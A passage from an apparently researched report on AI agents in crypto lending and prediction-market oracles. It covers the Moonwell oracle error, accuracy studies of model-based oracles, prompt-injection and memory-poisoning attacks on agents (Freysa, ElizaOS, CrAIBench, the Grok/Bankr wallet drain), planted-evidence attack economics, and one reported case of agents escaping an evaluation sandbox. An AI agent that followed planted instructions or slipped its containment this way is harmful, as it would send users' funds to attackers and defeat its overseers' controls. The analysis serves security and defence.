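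The sums overlap, so they cannot be added together. A borrower who lost the collateral but never repaid the loan still has the borrowed money, which is part of Moonwell's bad debt. The number of seized tokens is uncertain. Rekt reports 1,096 cbETH, worth $2.41 million at $2,200 each, but a net loss of $2.68 million would require at least 1,219 at that price. The later liquidations may explain the difference, since the compensation plan covers 14 to 18 February.

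Under the plan, borrowers would receive about $310,000 immediately and the remaining $2.37 million from Moonwell's future income over up to 12 months. The plan still needed approval from Moonwell's token holders when the article appeared.

The case attracted attention because the record of the code change named Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, as a co-author. Rekt's author concludes that the AI made the error. However, the contributions that the article attributes to Claude include a check for negative prices and the removal of unused code, but not the faulty cbETH setting. The evidence shows that Claude helped with the change and did not flag the mistake, but it does not show that Claude wrote the faulty line.

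GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, and human reviewers also missed the error when they reviewed the files, and 99.1% of the votes were in favour of the change. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. He still criticised the lack of rigorous testing. A test that rejected any cbETH price below $1,000 would have caught the error.

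### What an agent can do about a false price

Unlike most lending contracts, an agent can compare the oracle's price with other prices before it acts. This comparison helps most with decisions the agent makes itself.

Suppose ETH trades at $2,400 and the loan agent reads the price from a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,400,000 USDC. An attacker sells 33 ETH to the pool, which lowers its price to $2,249, just below the loan's liquidation price of $2,250. An agent that trusts the pool might sell 20 ETH there to reduce the debt. It would get about $44,130, compared with $47,060 before the attack. The attacker could then buy back the 33 ETH for $2,930 less than they sold it for, at the user's expense. An agent that checked two large exchanges would notice a gap of 6% and could wait.

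Recognising a false price is much less useful to an agent when the contract acts on that price automatically. Suppose the user had deposited 100 cbETH at Moonwell and owed $100,000. After the faulty change, the contract would have valued the deposit at $112. With an 80% limit, the agent would have had to repay all but $89.60 of the debt to prevent liquidation, but it had only $20,000. It would have needed to act before the change took effect, for example by running the proposed code on a copy of the blockchain, finding that the new price was $1.12, and withdrawing the collateral.

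An agent may have very little time to respond to a wrong price. In November 2025, a Chainlink oracle used by Moonwell valued the token wrsETH at about 1.65 million ETH. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds. An agent that calls a model several times before acting could easily take longer.

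An outside agent that checks a pool after each block will never see the distortion from a flash loan, because the price is back to normal when the transaction ends. But a contract that calls a model through an oracle may copy the pool's price into its request. If anyone can trigger that request, an attacker can do it during the flash loan, and the model receives a distorted price that no longer exists when it answers. The contract's author can avoid this by having the oracle nodes fetch current prices from several markets.

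Comparing price sources helps only if they do not share an error. Eisenberg's purchases raised the price of MNGO on outside exchanges, so an agent that compared those exchanges could have found that they roughly agreed. It would have needed other signs of manipulation, such as the speed of the rise or the small number of buyers.

Asking several models for a second opinion has a similar limit. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, three models that received the same evidence tended to make the same errors, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. The study covered event outcomes rather than prices, but several models that all read the same false price have no more information about the market than one model does.

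Some tools give an agent only one source of information by default. Base's documentation describes a plugin that lets an agent check the health of a Moonwell loan and prepare transactions for the user to approve. The plugin gets the loan's health from Moonwell's own service. That is the right source for predicting what the contract will do, but if the contract uses a false price, the reported health will also be false. The agent can detect this only if the developer adds an independent price source.

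For errors as large as Moonwell's, a fixed rule is faster and cheaper than a language model. A fall of perhaps 10% is harder to judge, because it could be manipulation or the start of a crash. A model might be able to tell which by reading the news and recent trades. But an agent that treats a real fall as manipulation can lose the collateral to liquidation. While the cause is unclear, repaying $20,000 is safer than selling ETH, because the user can usually borrow the money again if the alarm was false.

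Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often agents notice a falsified oracle or pool price before acting on it. Algithami's tests, which would include economic robustness, are only a proposal. After the Moonwell losses, the developer Mikko Ohtamaa gave Claude the faulty code change and asked which oracle address was wrong and why. He had therefore told the model that there was an error and what kind to look for, so even a correct answer would not show that an agent would have found it unprompted.

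A convincing test would mix false prices with real crashes, without telling the agent which was which. It would count the false prices the agent missed and the real crashes it ignored. It would then compare these results with those of a simple rule, such as rejecting any price more than 5% from the median of several exchanges.

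## Using language models to decide what happened

Prices suit oracles because every exchange publishes them as numbers. Many contracts depend on events that people describe only in words, such as who won an election or how badly a storm damaged a roof. Allen and colleagues point out that most oracles can relay only clean, structured data. Fully automated insurance on a blockchain is therefore limited to simple policies that pay when an agreed event occurs, such as the insurer AXA's since-discontinued flight-delay policy, Fizzy. Automating car insurance would require interpreting the driver's account, a police report and a repair shop's inspection.

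A model-based oracle gets its answer from a language model that reads evidence. Allen and colleagues expect it could handle such claims and settle prediction markets faster and more cheaply than people do. The same ability could also let a contract pay someone for a crime once the news reports it.

### From a question to a payout

In November 2025, traders bet on when the US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the market's rules relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website, which showed the shutdown continuing until 13 November. Traders who had picked 12 November lost. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes the case in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay published by a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies.

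A model-based oracle would handle such a question in six steps:

1. The market's author writes the question, the deadline and the criteria, including which sources count.
2. After the deadline, a program searches the web or queries a data service for evidence.
3. The model receives the question, the criteria and the evidence, and returns an answer with its reasoning.
4. The model also returns a confidence score, for example between 0 and 1.
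5. An oracle node signs the answer and sends it to the market's contract in a transaction.
6. The contract pays out, either at once or after a period in which people can dispute the answer.

In the shutdown market, a model that followed the news would have answered "12 November", which was wrong under the rules. A market's criteria can also leave the answer open. Trading in markets on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election exceeded $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. No model can work out from the evidence whether official announcements or credible reporting should count.

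Some systems avoid web searches for evidence where they can. UMA (2025) describes its experimental Optimistic Truth Bot, which sends questions about prices and sports to a program that gets the figure directly from an exchange or a sports data service. Other questions go to Perplexity, an AI search service. Another program, the overseer, then checks the answer and rejects it if Polymarket's prices imply a probability of at least 85% for the opposite answer. After four failed attempts, the bot returns "Too Early" and tries again five minutes later. As of July 2025, the bot posted its answers on social media but did not submit them to the oracle.

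The model writes its confidence score as text, like the rest of its answer. Unless someone has checked its scores against known outcomes, a score of 0.9 doesn't show that the model is right nine times out of ten.

An operator could also change the model or its prompt after people have placed their bets. Hall proposes recording the model version and prompt on the blockchain when the market opens, so that traders can inspect both before betting. The record helps only if the operator can prove that the recorded version produced the answer, and if the model's developer still offers that version when the market closes.

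### Three models and 1,189 questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a thesis by Tarun Kota at Yale, tested whether several models together make a better oracle than one. Kota used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market whose own staff decide the outcomes. All the markets closed on or after 1 May 2025, a date he chose so that the models would not have seen the outcomes in training. A search engine found up to ten sources for each question, and every model received the same sources.

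Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third came from OpenAI, but the thesis calls it GPT-5 nano when describing the method and GPT-4o in the results. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no". The right answer was "no" for 59% of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 59%.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI's model alone | 82.34% |
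| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat DeepSeek by 12 questions out of 1,189. Kota calls the gain statistically significant, but the thesis reports no paired test of those two results. The questions also come from only 703 separate markets, so they are not 1,189 independent trials.

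Voting would help much more if the models made their mistakes independently. Suppose that each is right with a probability of 0.82. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914

That would be about 91%, roughly eight points more than the models achieved. They fell short because they tended to fail on the same questions. DeepSeek was wrong on a share a = 0.176 of the questions and Llama on b = 0.188, and the correlation between their errors was r = 0.689. The share on which both were wrong is:

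ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)) = 0.033 + 0.102 = 0.135

If their errors had been independent, DeepSeek and Llama would both have been wrong on only 3.3% of questions. Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. The OpenAI model's errors were less closely correlated with the others' (0.529 and 0.580), but still far from independent. All three models got the same 114 questions wrong, compared with about 7 expected if their errors were independent.

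Kota's examples show how this happens. Three models were asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered "no". They were also asked whether the S&P 500 index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of a report as evidence that the index had not risen that high. A fourth model reading the same pages would probably have made the same mistakes, but a data service could have supplied the index value.

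Sometimes the sources contained the relevant evidence. The question in one market was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, and all three models identified this, but they still answered "no" because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

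In the debate, each model first answered alone, then read the others' reasoning and could change its answer. The debate did not help. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, making 45 worse and 43 better. Kota attributes the fall to 76% to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but these figures do not support that as the main cause. With so little net change, the models must have been right only about 76% of the time before they saw each other's reasoning, compared with 82% when he tested them separately. Something else must have differed between the two runs.

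### Other tests and their questions

Published accuracy figures for such systems range from about 78% to 95%, and much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. In Kota's test, the weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions, 79.4% of political ones and 66.1% of those about cryptocurrency. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that GPT-4o was right on 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, with accuracy again highest on sports (99.7%), followed by cryptocurrency (85.0%) and politics (84.3%).

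These figures come from Chainlink, which sells oracle services. It included only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which the press is more likely to have covered. Kota also notes that Chainlink did not exclude events the model might have seen in training.

The models were particularly weak on questions about time. Chainlink's examples are whether an interest rate rise came before or after a report on economic growth, and whether Elon Musk posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Rewriting questions with explicit dates improved the answers, although Chainlink does not say by how much.

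UMA's results are also self-reported. An early attempt reached only about 60% accuracy, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). UMA (2025) reports that the Optimistic Truth Bot was about 78% accurate on more than 3,000 markets, and 99.3% accurate on sports and asset prices. It was 72% accurate on markets about how often someone would say a certain word, excluding those that people had settled as "too early". These markets require the bot to find the right broadcast, obtain a transcript and count the uses of the word.

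UMA's figure rises to 95% when questions whose outcome was "too early" or an even split are excluded. One UMA post attributes the gap to the bot's caution, and another attributes it to premature or low-confidence answers. The difference matters because waiting too long delays a payment, while answering too soon may send it to the wrong people.

For comparison, Allen and colleagues put the accuracy of human answers to UMA at 98.2%. UMA's post gives that number as the share of answers that nobody disputed, and an undisputed answer can still be wrong. UMA adds that people disputed only 0.4% of answers over accuracy rather than timing.

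In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) looked only at harder cases, using 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed before reaching a final answer. They asked five models with web access to settle each market three times and took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final decision in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%. GPT-4o agreed in 78.4%, and a version of it built for web search in 71.4%.

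These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters. In the market on President Zelenskyy's suit, UMA decided that he had not worn one, although the BBC and the New York Post had described his outfit as a suit. A model that agreed with those outlets would count as wrong. If a few large token holders swung a vote to a false answer, a model would score higher by giving the same answer.

The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but they do not describe a filter that enforced this. A model that found a later report could have copied the outcome. Repeating the question does not reliably reveal errors. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the markets, yet it disagreed with UMA on more than 10%.

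*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, in which a system of web-research agents settled questions with an estimated accuracy of about 95%. The same system had written the 1,499 questions. The researchers judged about 96% of such questions to be verifiable and unambiguous, which they estimate is a higher share than on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people curate the questions. The test questions may therefore have been easier to settle than most.

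None of these studies tested the strongest models available in October 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes in reading and reasoning, so their error rates are probably lower than those above. They still could not have learned about Glen Powell from ten pages that did not mention him. No one has measured whether their errors are less correlated. Chainlink itself doubts that combining models will remove shared biases, because developers increasingly train them on the same data.

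### Living with wrong answers

Allen and colleagues describe three ways to use an oracle that sometimes errs: keeping the stakes low, letting people correct its errors, or having the model decline to answer when it is unsure.

Keeping the stakes low limits the loss from a single mistake. At the weighted vote's error rate of about 17%, a market with $1,000 to pay out would send about $170 to the wrong side on average. But the limit does not cover other contracts that use the market's answer. The answer is public on the blockchain, so they can copy it without paying, which Allen and colleagues call freeloading. A $1,000 market could then determine the outcome of a contract with $1 million at stake.

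Hall argues that a model needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can adjust their prices for its faults. Suppose traders think an event has probability p, and the oracle answers correctly with probability c whatever the outcome. A "yes" share that pays $1 is then worth:

cp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

If an event has a 95% chance of happening (p = 0.95) and the model that resolves the market is right 83% of the time (c = 0.83), a share that pays $1 on "yes" is worth about $0.80. Trading can continue at that price, but a newspaper that quotes it as the event's probability will understate the probability by 15 points. Errors are more harmful in insurance, because knowing the model's error rate in advance doesn't help a family whose valid claim it rejects.

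UMA prefers to have people correct the AI, which it sums up as "AI proposes and humans decide". That requires people to notice the mistakes. A bot that is right 95% of the time would get 500 out of 10,000 proposals wrong. People currently dispute 1.8% of UMA's proposals, or 180 out of 10,000, and more than 80% of those disputes are about timing. To catch the bot's mistakes, people would have to dispute proposals far more often, and UMA lists how to motivate them as an open question.

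The task may also become harder as the model improves, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to look. Showing the reviewer the model's reasoning may not help. Kota cites research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If a challenge goes to a vote, some of the token holders voting may have bet on the outcome.

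Choosing human proposers more carefully may achieve as much as adding a model. Polymarket limited proposals on some markets to people with a good record. In UMA's own first-month comparison, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, though some of the fall could reflect a different mix of markets.

Abstention has the best figures so far. Kota's system did not let a model decline a question, but he calculated what would happen if people took over whenever the models disagreed or their average confidence was low:

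| Settled automatically | Questions | Wrong answers | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by majority vote | 1,189 | 203 | 0 |
| Only unanimous answers | 978 | 114 | 211 |
| Only unanimous answers with high confidence | 563 | 12 | 626 |

Under the strictest rule, 47% of the questions were answered automatically, and 97.87% of those answers were correct. About one automatic payment in 47 would still be wrong. Kota set the confidence threshold at 0.91, the median for the same questions he used to measure accuracy, so accuracy may be lower on new questions.

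The models' confidence was useful only when they agreed. On the 46 questions where they disagreed despite high average confidence, the majority answer was right 57% of the time. A contract that relies on one model's confidence score cannot detect such disagreements.

A model that can answer "not enough evidence" would have had good reason to do so on the S&P 500 question, where it had only old forecasts. The Glen Powell question is harder because the sources included several credible lists of hosts and looked complete. Allowing a model to give this answer therefore reduces errors from missing evidence but does not eliminate them.

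It would also help to know in advance which markets need people, but this seems hard to predict from the wording of their rules. Wen and colleagues gave models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which were later disputed. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Planted evidence

Someone with money on a market may decide to supply the evidence. Suppose a market asks whether a small company will announce a merger by Friday, and "yes" shares cost 5 cents. An attacker buys 100,000 of them for $5,000, then spends $10,000 to place false reports of a merger on minor news sites. If the oracle settles on "yes", the shares pay $100,000. With a probability s of success, the attack is profitable on average when:

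100,000 × s > 15,000, which means s > 0.15

An oracle that resisted four out of five such attempts would still be worth attacking. The reports only have to look like news. They do not need to contain hidden instructions to the model, which would be a different kind of attack, and a proof of origin would not show that they are false.

Hall describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine whose rules relied on one online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. He argues that a model that reads many different sources is harder to manipulate than a single page, and that planting stories in major outlets is expensive. That is plausible for a presidential election, but an obscure event may have only two or three honest reports, or none, and then the planted pages may be the only ones that answer the question directly.

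Hall's proposal to publish the model and prompt in advance also helps attackers, who can run the same model privately on draft articles and revise them until it answers "yes". They cannot test drafts on human voters this way, because the voters' reactions are unknown until they vote.

Using several models gives little protection against false reports if all the models read the same pages. A false report that convinced all three models in Kota's system would produce a unanimous answer, possibly with high confidence, and the contract would pay without review. If it convinced only two, the models would disagree and the question would go to people. Kota raises this possibility but does not test it.

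An attacker can undermine a check against the market's price, such as the one UMA's overseer makes, by trading in that market. Pushing the price of a false answer above 85% could make the overseer reject the true one. The bot would then wait instead of paying the wrong side, but the check would no longer help it detect that the planted reports are false.

A high average accuracy is little evidence that an oracle can resist manipulation. The studies counted each question equally and did not deliberately add false evidence, whereas an attacker would choose the question with the thinnest evidence and the largest payout. Suppose an oracle correctly settles 999 markets worth $1,000 each but gets one worth $2 million wrong. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but it has sent two-thirds of the money to the wrong people.

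Allen and colleagues don't consider attacks when they discuss accuracy. Kota proposes, as future work, inserting false documents into the evidence at different rates. The most useful result for someone writing a contract would be the minimum cost of changing the answer with planted pages, because a market that pays out less than that is not worth attacking.

Until someone measures this, a waiting period before payment is probably a better defence than another model. It gives the outlet time to correct a false report, and gives traders who would lose money time to find the report and object. This protection is weakest in small markets, where few traders have enough at stake to investigate. A false report is cheaper to produce for a small market than for a large one only if it takes less work.

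## Hostile instructions in the data an agent reads

Besides planting false news reports to mislead a model, an attacker can plant text that the model takes as an instruction, such as a line on a web page that directs any agent reading it to send money to a certain address. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. A well-written program sends a database the command and the customer's name separately, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database stores it as text instead of running it. Processors apply a similar principle when they mark an area of memory as writable or executable, but not both.

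*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, explains that language models lack this separation. The mandate and any outside text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model not to follow instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to ignore those instructions.

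Telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside text would not work either, because the loan agent must follow a new lending service's documentation in order to use the service. The model therefore has to distinguish useful instructions from hostile ones, and an attacker can write hostile instructions that look useful.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe everything the model receives as a context with four parts:

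c = (p, d, k, h)

The model assigns a probability to each possible action based on the user's request, data from outside, fixed knowledge and the stored history of earlier interactions. An attacker tries to raise the probability of a harmful action by adding text to the request, the outside data or the history.

### Freysa and the value of many attempts

Freysa, a game that ran on Base in November 2024, let the public attack an agent directly through its prompt. The agent held a prize in ether, and its instructions forbade it to release the money. Anyone could pay a fee to send it one message, and most of each fee went into the prize. On the 482nd attempt, a participant won about $47,000 by getting the model to treat its tool for sending money out as one for receiving it.

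The agent had resisted 481 messages, which would look like an excellent record in most tests. Alqithami proposes that an agent which resists fewer than 99% of injections is unfit to operate on its own. But if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt to manipulate an agent independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 482. Freysa's players could read earlier attempts, so their chances probably improved as the game went on. They also paid for each message, so an attacker who can write to an agent for free has even less reason to stop.

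### How outside text reaches an agent

Most agents do not invite strangers to argue with them, but they read a great deal that strangers can write:

| Route | Who can write there |
|---|---|
| Posts and chat messages | Anyone on the platform or in the group |
| Web pages and documents | The owner, and often anyone who can add a comment |
| Token names, contract descriptions and notes attached to payments | Anyone who pays for a transaction |
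| Tool descriptions and error messages | The tool's developer, or whoever runs the service behind it |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose messages the agent saves, or who can write to its database |

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026), a survey, points out that the blockchain itself can carry hostile instructions to an agent. An attacker can create a token with an instruction in its name and send it to the agent's account, which normally cannot refuse it. When the agent lists its balances, the name becomes part of the model's input. Running its own node does not protect the agent, because the name really is recorded on the blockchain.

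Tool descriptions are a harder case because the agent is supposed to follow them. They tell the model what a tool does and when to call it. If an outside developer supplies the tool, the user trusts that developer's text almost as much as the mandate.

### Planted memories on ElizaOS

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that trade tokens and use social media. According to its developers' figures from 2025, agents built with it managed more than $25 million. Patlan and colleagues gave one such agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to it on X with a plain request for 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real money. ElizaOS kept the private keys away from the model, as designed, but the model could still call the tool that sends payments.

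The researchers then put markers around text from X and told the model to treat it as untrusted. This stopped the simple attack but failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The record of that transfer was in the agent's history, so a stranger's request resembled something the agent had already done with approval.

ElizaOS stored its conversations with all users on all platforms in one database and added past entries to the model's input. The researchers exploited this by sending a Discord message that contained a harmless question and an invented history of transfers. The agent answered the question, and the software saved the whole message. When another user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer on a test network, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address.

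In the notation above, hostile text that arrives in p or d in one round becomes part of h in the next. Deleting the original message or restarting the agent does not remove the copy in the database, so the attack can outlast the session. Because the user on X made a genuine request, a filter that checked only new messages would not have flagged it.

An attacker with access to the database can manipulate the agent without sending it a message. In another test, the researchers inserted an entry directly into the database, and the agent diverted a transfer from the recipient the user had specified.

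### Four models and 564 attacks

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure the problem, using 135 multi-step tasks such as transferring tokens, trading them and voting on proposals. They combined these tasks with hostile text to make 564 attack cases. In one version the text was in data the agent fetched, and in the other it was in the agent's memory. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as changing the recipient of a payment.

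The table pools the results across all tasks. The security prompt warned the model about harmful instructions in its memory and tool outputs.

| Model | Fetched data, standard prompt | Fetched data, security prompt | Memory, standard prompt | Memory, security prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 58% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 95% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | 78% | 64% |
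| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 75% | 51% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always resisted hostile text in fetched data but followed most of the planted memories. The researchers attribute the difference to models' trust in their own history. The benchmark's design may also contribute. It supplies memories alongside the user's request but fetched data as tool output, so a model that has learned to distrust tool output may still trust the memories.

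A third prompt instructed the model to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction. This lowered the success rate of planted memories to 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 48% for GPT-4o. But it also reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o completed without any attack, from 122 of 135 with the standard prompt to 25.

Training worked better than prompting in a smaller test. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. Successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%), and the model remained just as useful. But the test used only single-step tasks and a fixed set of attacks, so it did not measure how the model would fare against someone who kept changing the text until it worked.

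### Newer models

These four models are now old. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five newer ones: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each controlled OpenClaw, a popular agent program, on a server with working email, chat accounts and a real Solana wallet with a small balance. The 169 attacks had five goals, including an unauthorised transfer from the wallet. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

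The model with the lowest rate failed in 18 of the 169 cases. In 15 of the 169, a stranger in a group chat asked the agent to send money from the wallet, and all five models did so every time. The most resistant model therefore failed in only three of the other 154 cases.

This pattern suggests that where a text appears in the model's input can matter more than its wording. Zhao and colleagues note that software may pass outside messages to the model in a role reserved for instructions. A model that respects the roles will then obey whoever sent those messages. The developer can fix this error without changing the model, by labelling these messages as outside data and accepting instructions only from the owner's account.

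In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) ran 20 episodes with agents based on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a Haiku model. Most injections failed, but both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a contract that supposedly moved ETH to another chain but instead forwarded it to the attacker. Checks outside the models blocked the deposit. Twenty episodes are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a recent model can still fall for such an attack.

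Tests with a fixed list of attacks probably overstate how safe the newer models are. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an attacker made up of several agents that share notes as they search for successful injections. Every model in the study was much less resistant to a more capable attacker. Progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders, so a model that resists current attacks may not resist those developed a year later.

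### The Grok and Bankr incidents

The service Bankr trades tokens in response to plain-language requests, including posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026, Grok's wallet sent 3 billion DRB tokens to an attacker's address. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* identifies the transaction on Base and values the tokens at about $174,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

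In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's team confirmed that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". The team added that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr does not hold the wallet's keys. Grok's account also called the incident prompt injection, but a chatbot's post cannot substitute for an investigation by xAI.

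The details are less certain. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it and repeated it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, which treated the reply as an order.

A membership token in Grok's wallet had unlocked wider transfer rights. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave Grok this token, but The Insider reports that the attacker found it there. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* treats the token as only one part of the permissions involved.

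By this description, the order came from Grok's account, which was entitled to give it, so Bankr's model did not have to mistake a stranger for the owner. The mistake was to assume that everything Grok posted was a decision about Grok's money, even though anyone on X could get Grok to repeat a text.

The Insider reports that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies, but the latest version at the time lacked this protection. A Bankr developer said that 80% of the money had been returned, and Bankr has since blocked commands from Grok's replies again.

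The second incident is much less clear. On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse the users, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). One estimate of the loss is $170,000 or more, while three addresses that an investigator linked to the attacker held $440,000.

Several reports again blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, citing Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist. But his post, reproduced in The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026), attributes this explanation to a reply from Bankr's bot, so the explanation may have come from a language model that had no information about the cause.

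Some evidence suggests a different cause. Austen Allred, one of the victims, saw no sign that anyone had logged in to his Bankr account, which would also fit a theft of private keys. Bankr told affected users to create new wallets on a clean device and check their computers for malware. Only the incident of 4 May is reliable evidence of a loss from prompt injection.

### Rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program from an unknown source. The paper reviews eleven attacks on real agents and proposes three mechanisms that would prevent many of them. Allen and colleagues likewise expect protections within the model to be inadequate as agents gain autonomy.

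Separating instructions from data would prevent prompt injection. No one has built a model that provably does this, and the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around a model's own attempts to separate them. Even a perfect separation would not stop false data. A web page that gives the wrong address for a lender contains no instruction, but the agent may still copy the address into a payment.

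**Minimum permissions** limit what the agent can do after an attack succeeds. A program outside the model checks each action against a fixed policy and rejects any that the policy does not allow. If the policy lets the loan agent send stablecoin only to the lending contract, a hostile web page cannot divert the $20,000 to another address. Turning a mandate into such a policy is difficult. "Sell ETH only as a last resort" is clear to a person but does not specify a price or an amount. A model could translate it, but then the policy would again depend on a model's judgement.

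**Information flow control** labels each piece of data with its source and restricts how the agent may use it. For example, a news site could influence whether the loan agent repays, but could never supply the recipient's address. But nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so the output must carry the labels of everything the model has read. Once the agent had read one web page, every later action would count as influenced by the web, and a strict rule would block even a sensible repayment. A person or a trusted program can authorise exceptions, but deciding which exceptions are safe is an old problem in computer security.

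Labels may be more practical for memory. The survey of agentic commerce proposes labelling each entry with its source and time, rejecting entries from untrusted sources, and comparing the agent's recorded transactions with those on the blockchain. ElizaOS could then have identified the invented transfers as text from a stranger on Discord.

Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that filters incoming text and checks each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence either blocked or sent to a person for review every attack that would otherwise have reached its goal. It interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. The researchers designed the defence around their own benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection.

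A check outside the model cannot catch a harmful action that its policy permits. An attacker could persuade the loan agent to borrow more just before a fall in price, or to sell ETH through a pool that pays slightly too little. Ghosh tested a guard against ten attempts to drain a wallet through many small, bad trades, each within the limits. Nine attempts got through, and only a cap on total losses contained the damage, which reached at most $4,760. A well-trained model might detect that the trades made no sense. Training and outside checks cover different failures, so neither can replace the other.

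In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during an internal evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but a shared service for downloading software could make requests for them. A common objection to restricting agents is that capable ones will find a way around any restriction. The position paper blames the design, which left an indirect route open, and does not accept that containment is hopeless. This explanation is reasonable, but it could be given after any escape, so it is little help in estimating how often developers will get the design right.

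Bankr's loss on 4 May shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. A simple rule outside the model would have prevented it. Bankr had already written that rule but left it out of the new version.

Restricting a wallet should still be easier than restricting an agent with full access to a computer. A general-purpose agent can leak data through web requests, files or shell commands, whereas a payment from an ordinary account needs a signature, so a check can run before signing. The check has to cover every kind of signature. Ghosh's guard does not cover permits, signed messages that let someone else withdraw tokens later without a transaction from the owner.

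## How an agent's objective is encoded and how well agents pursue it

An agent that reads accurate prices and ignores every planted instruction can still lose money if its objective leaves out something the user cares about. The owner of the example loan wants to keep 100 ETH, avoid liquidation and pay little in fees. A developer can encode these wishes as fixed rules, a text mandate or a reward function.

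### The same goal as rules, text and a reward

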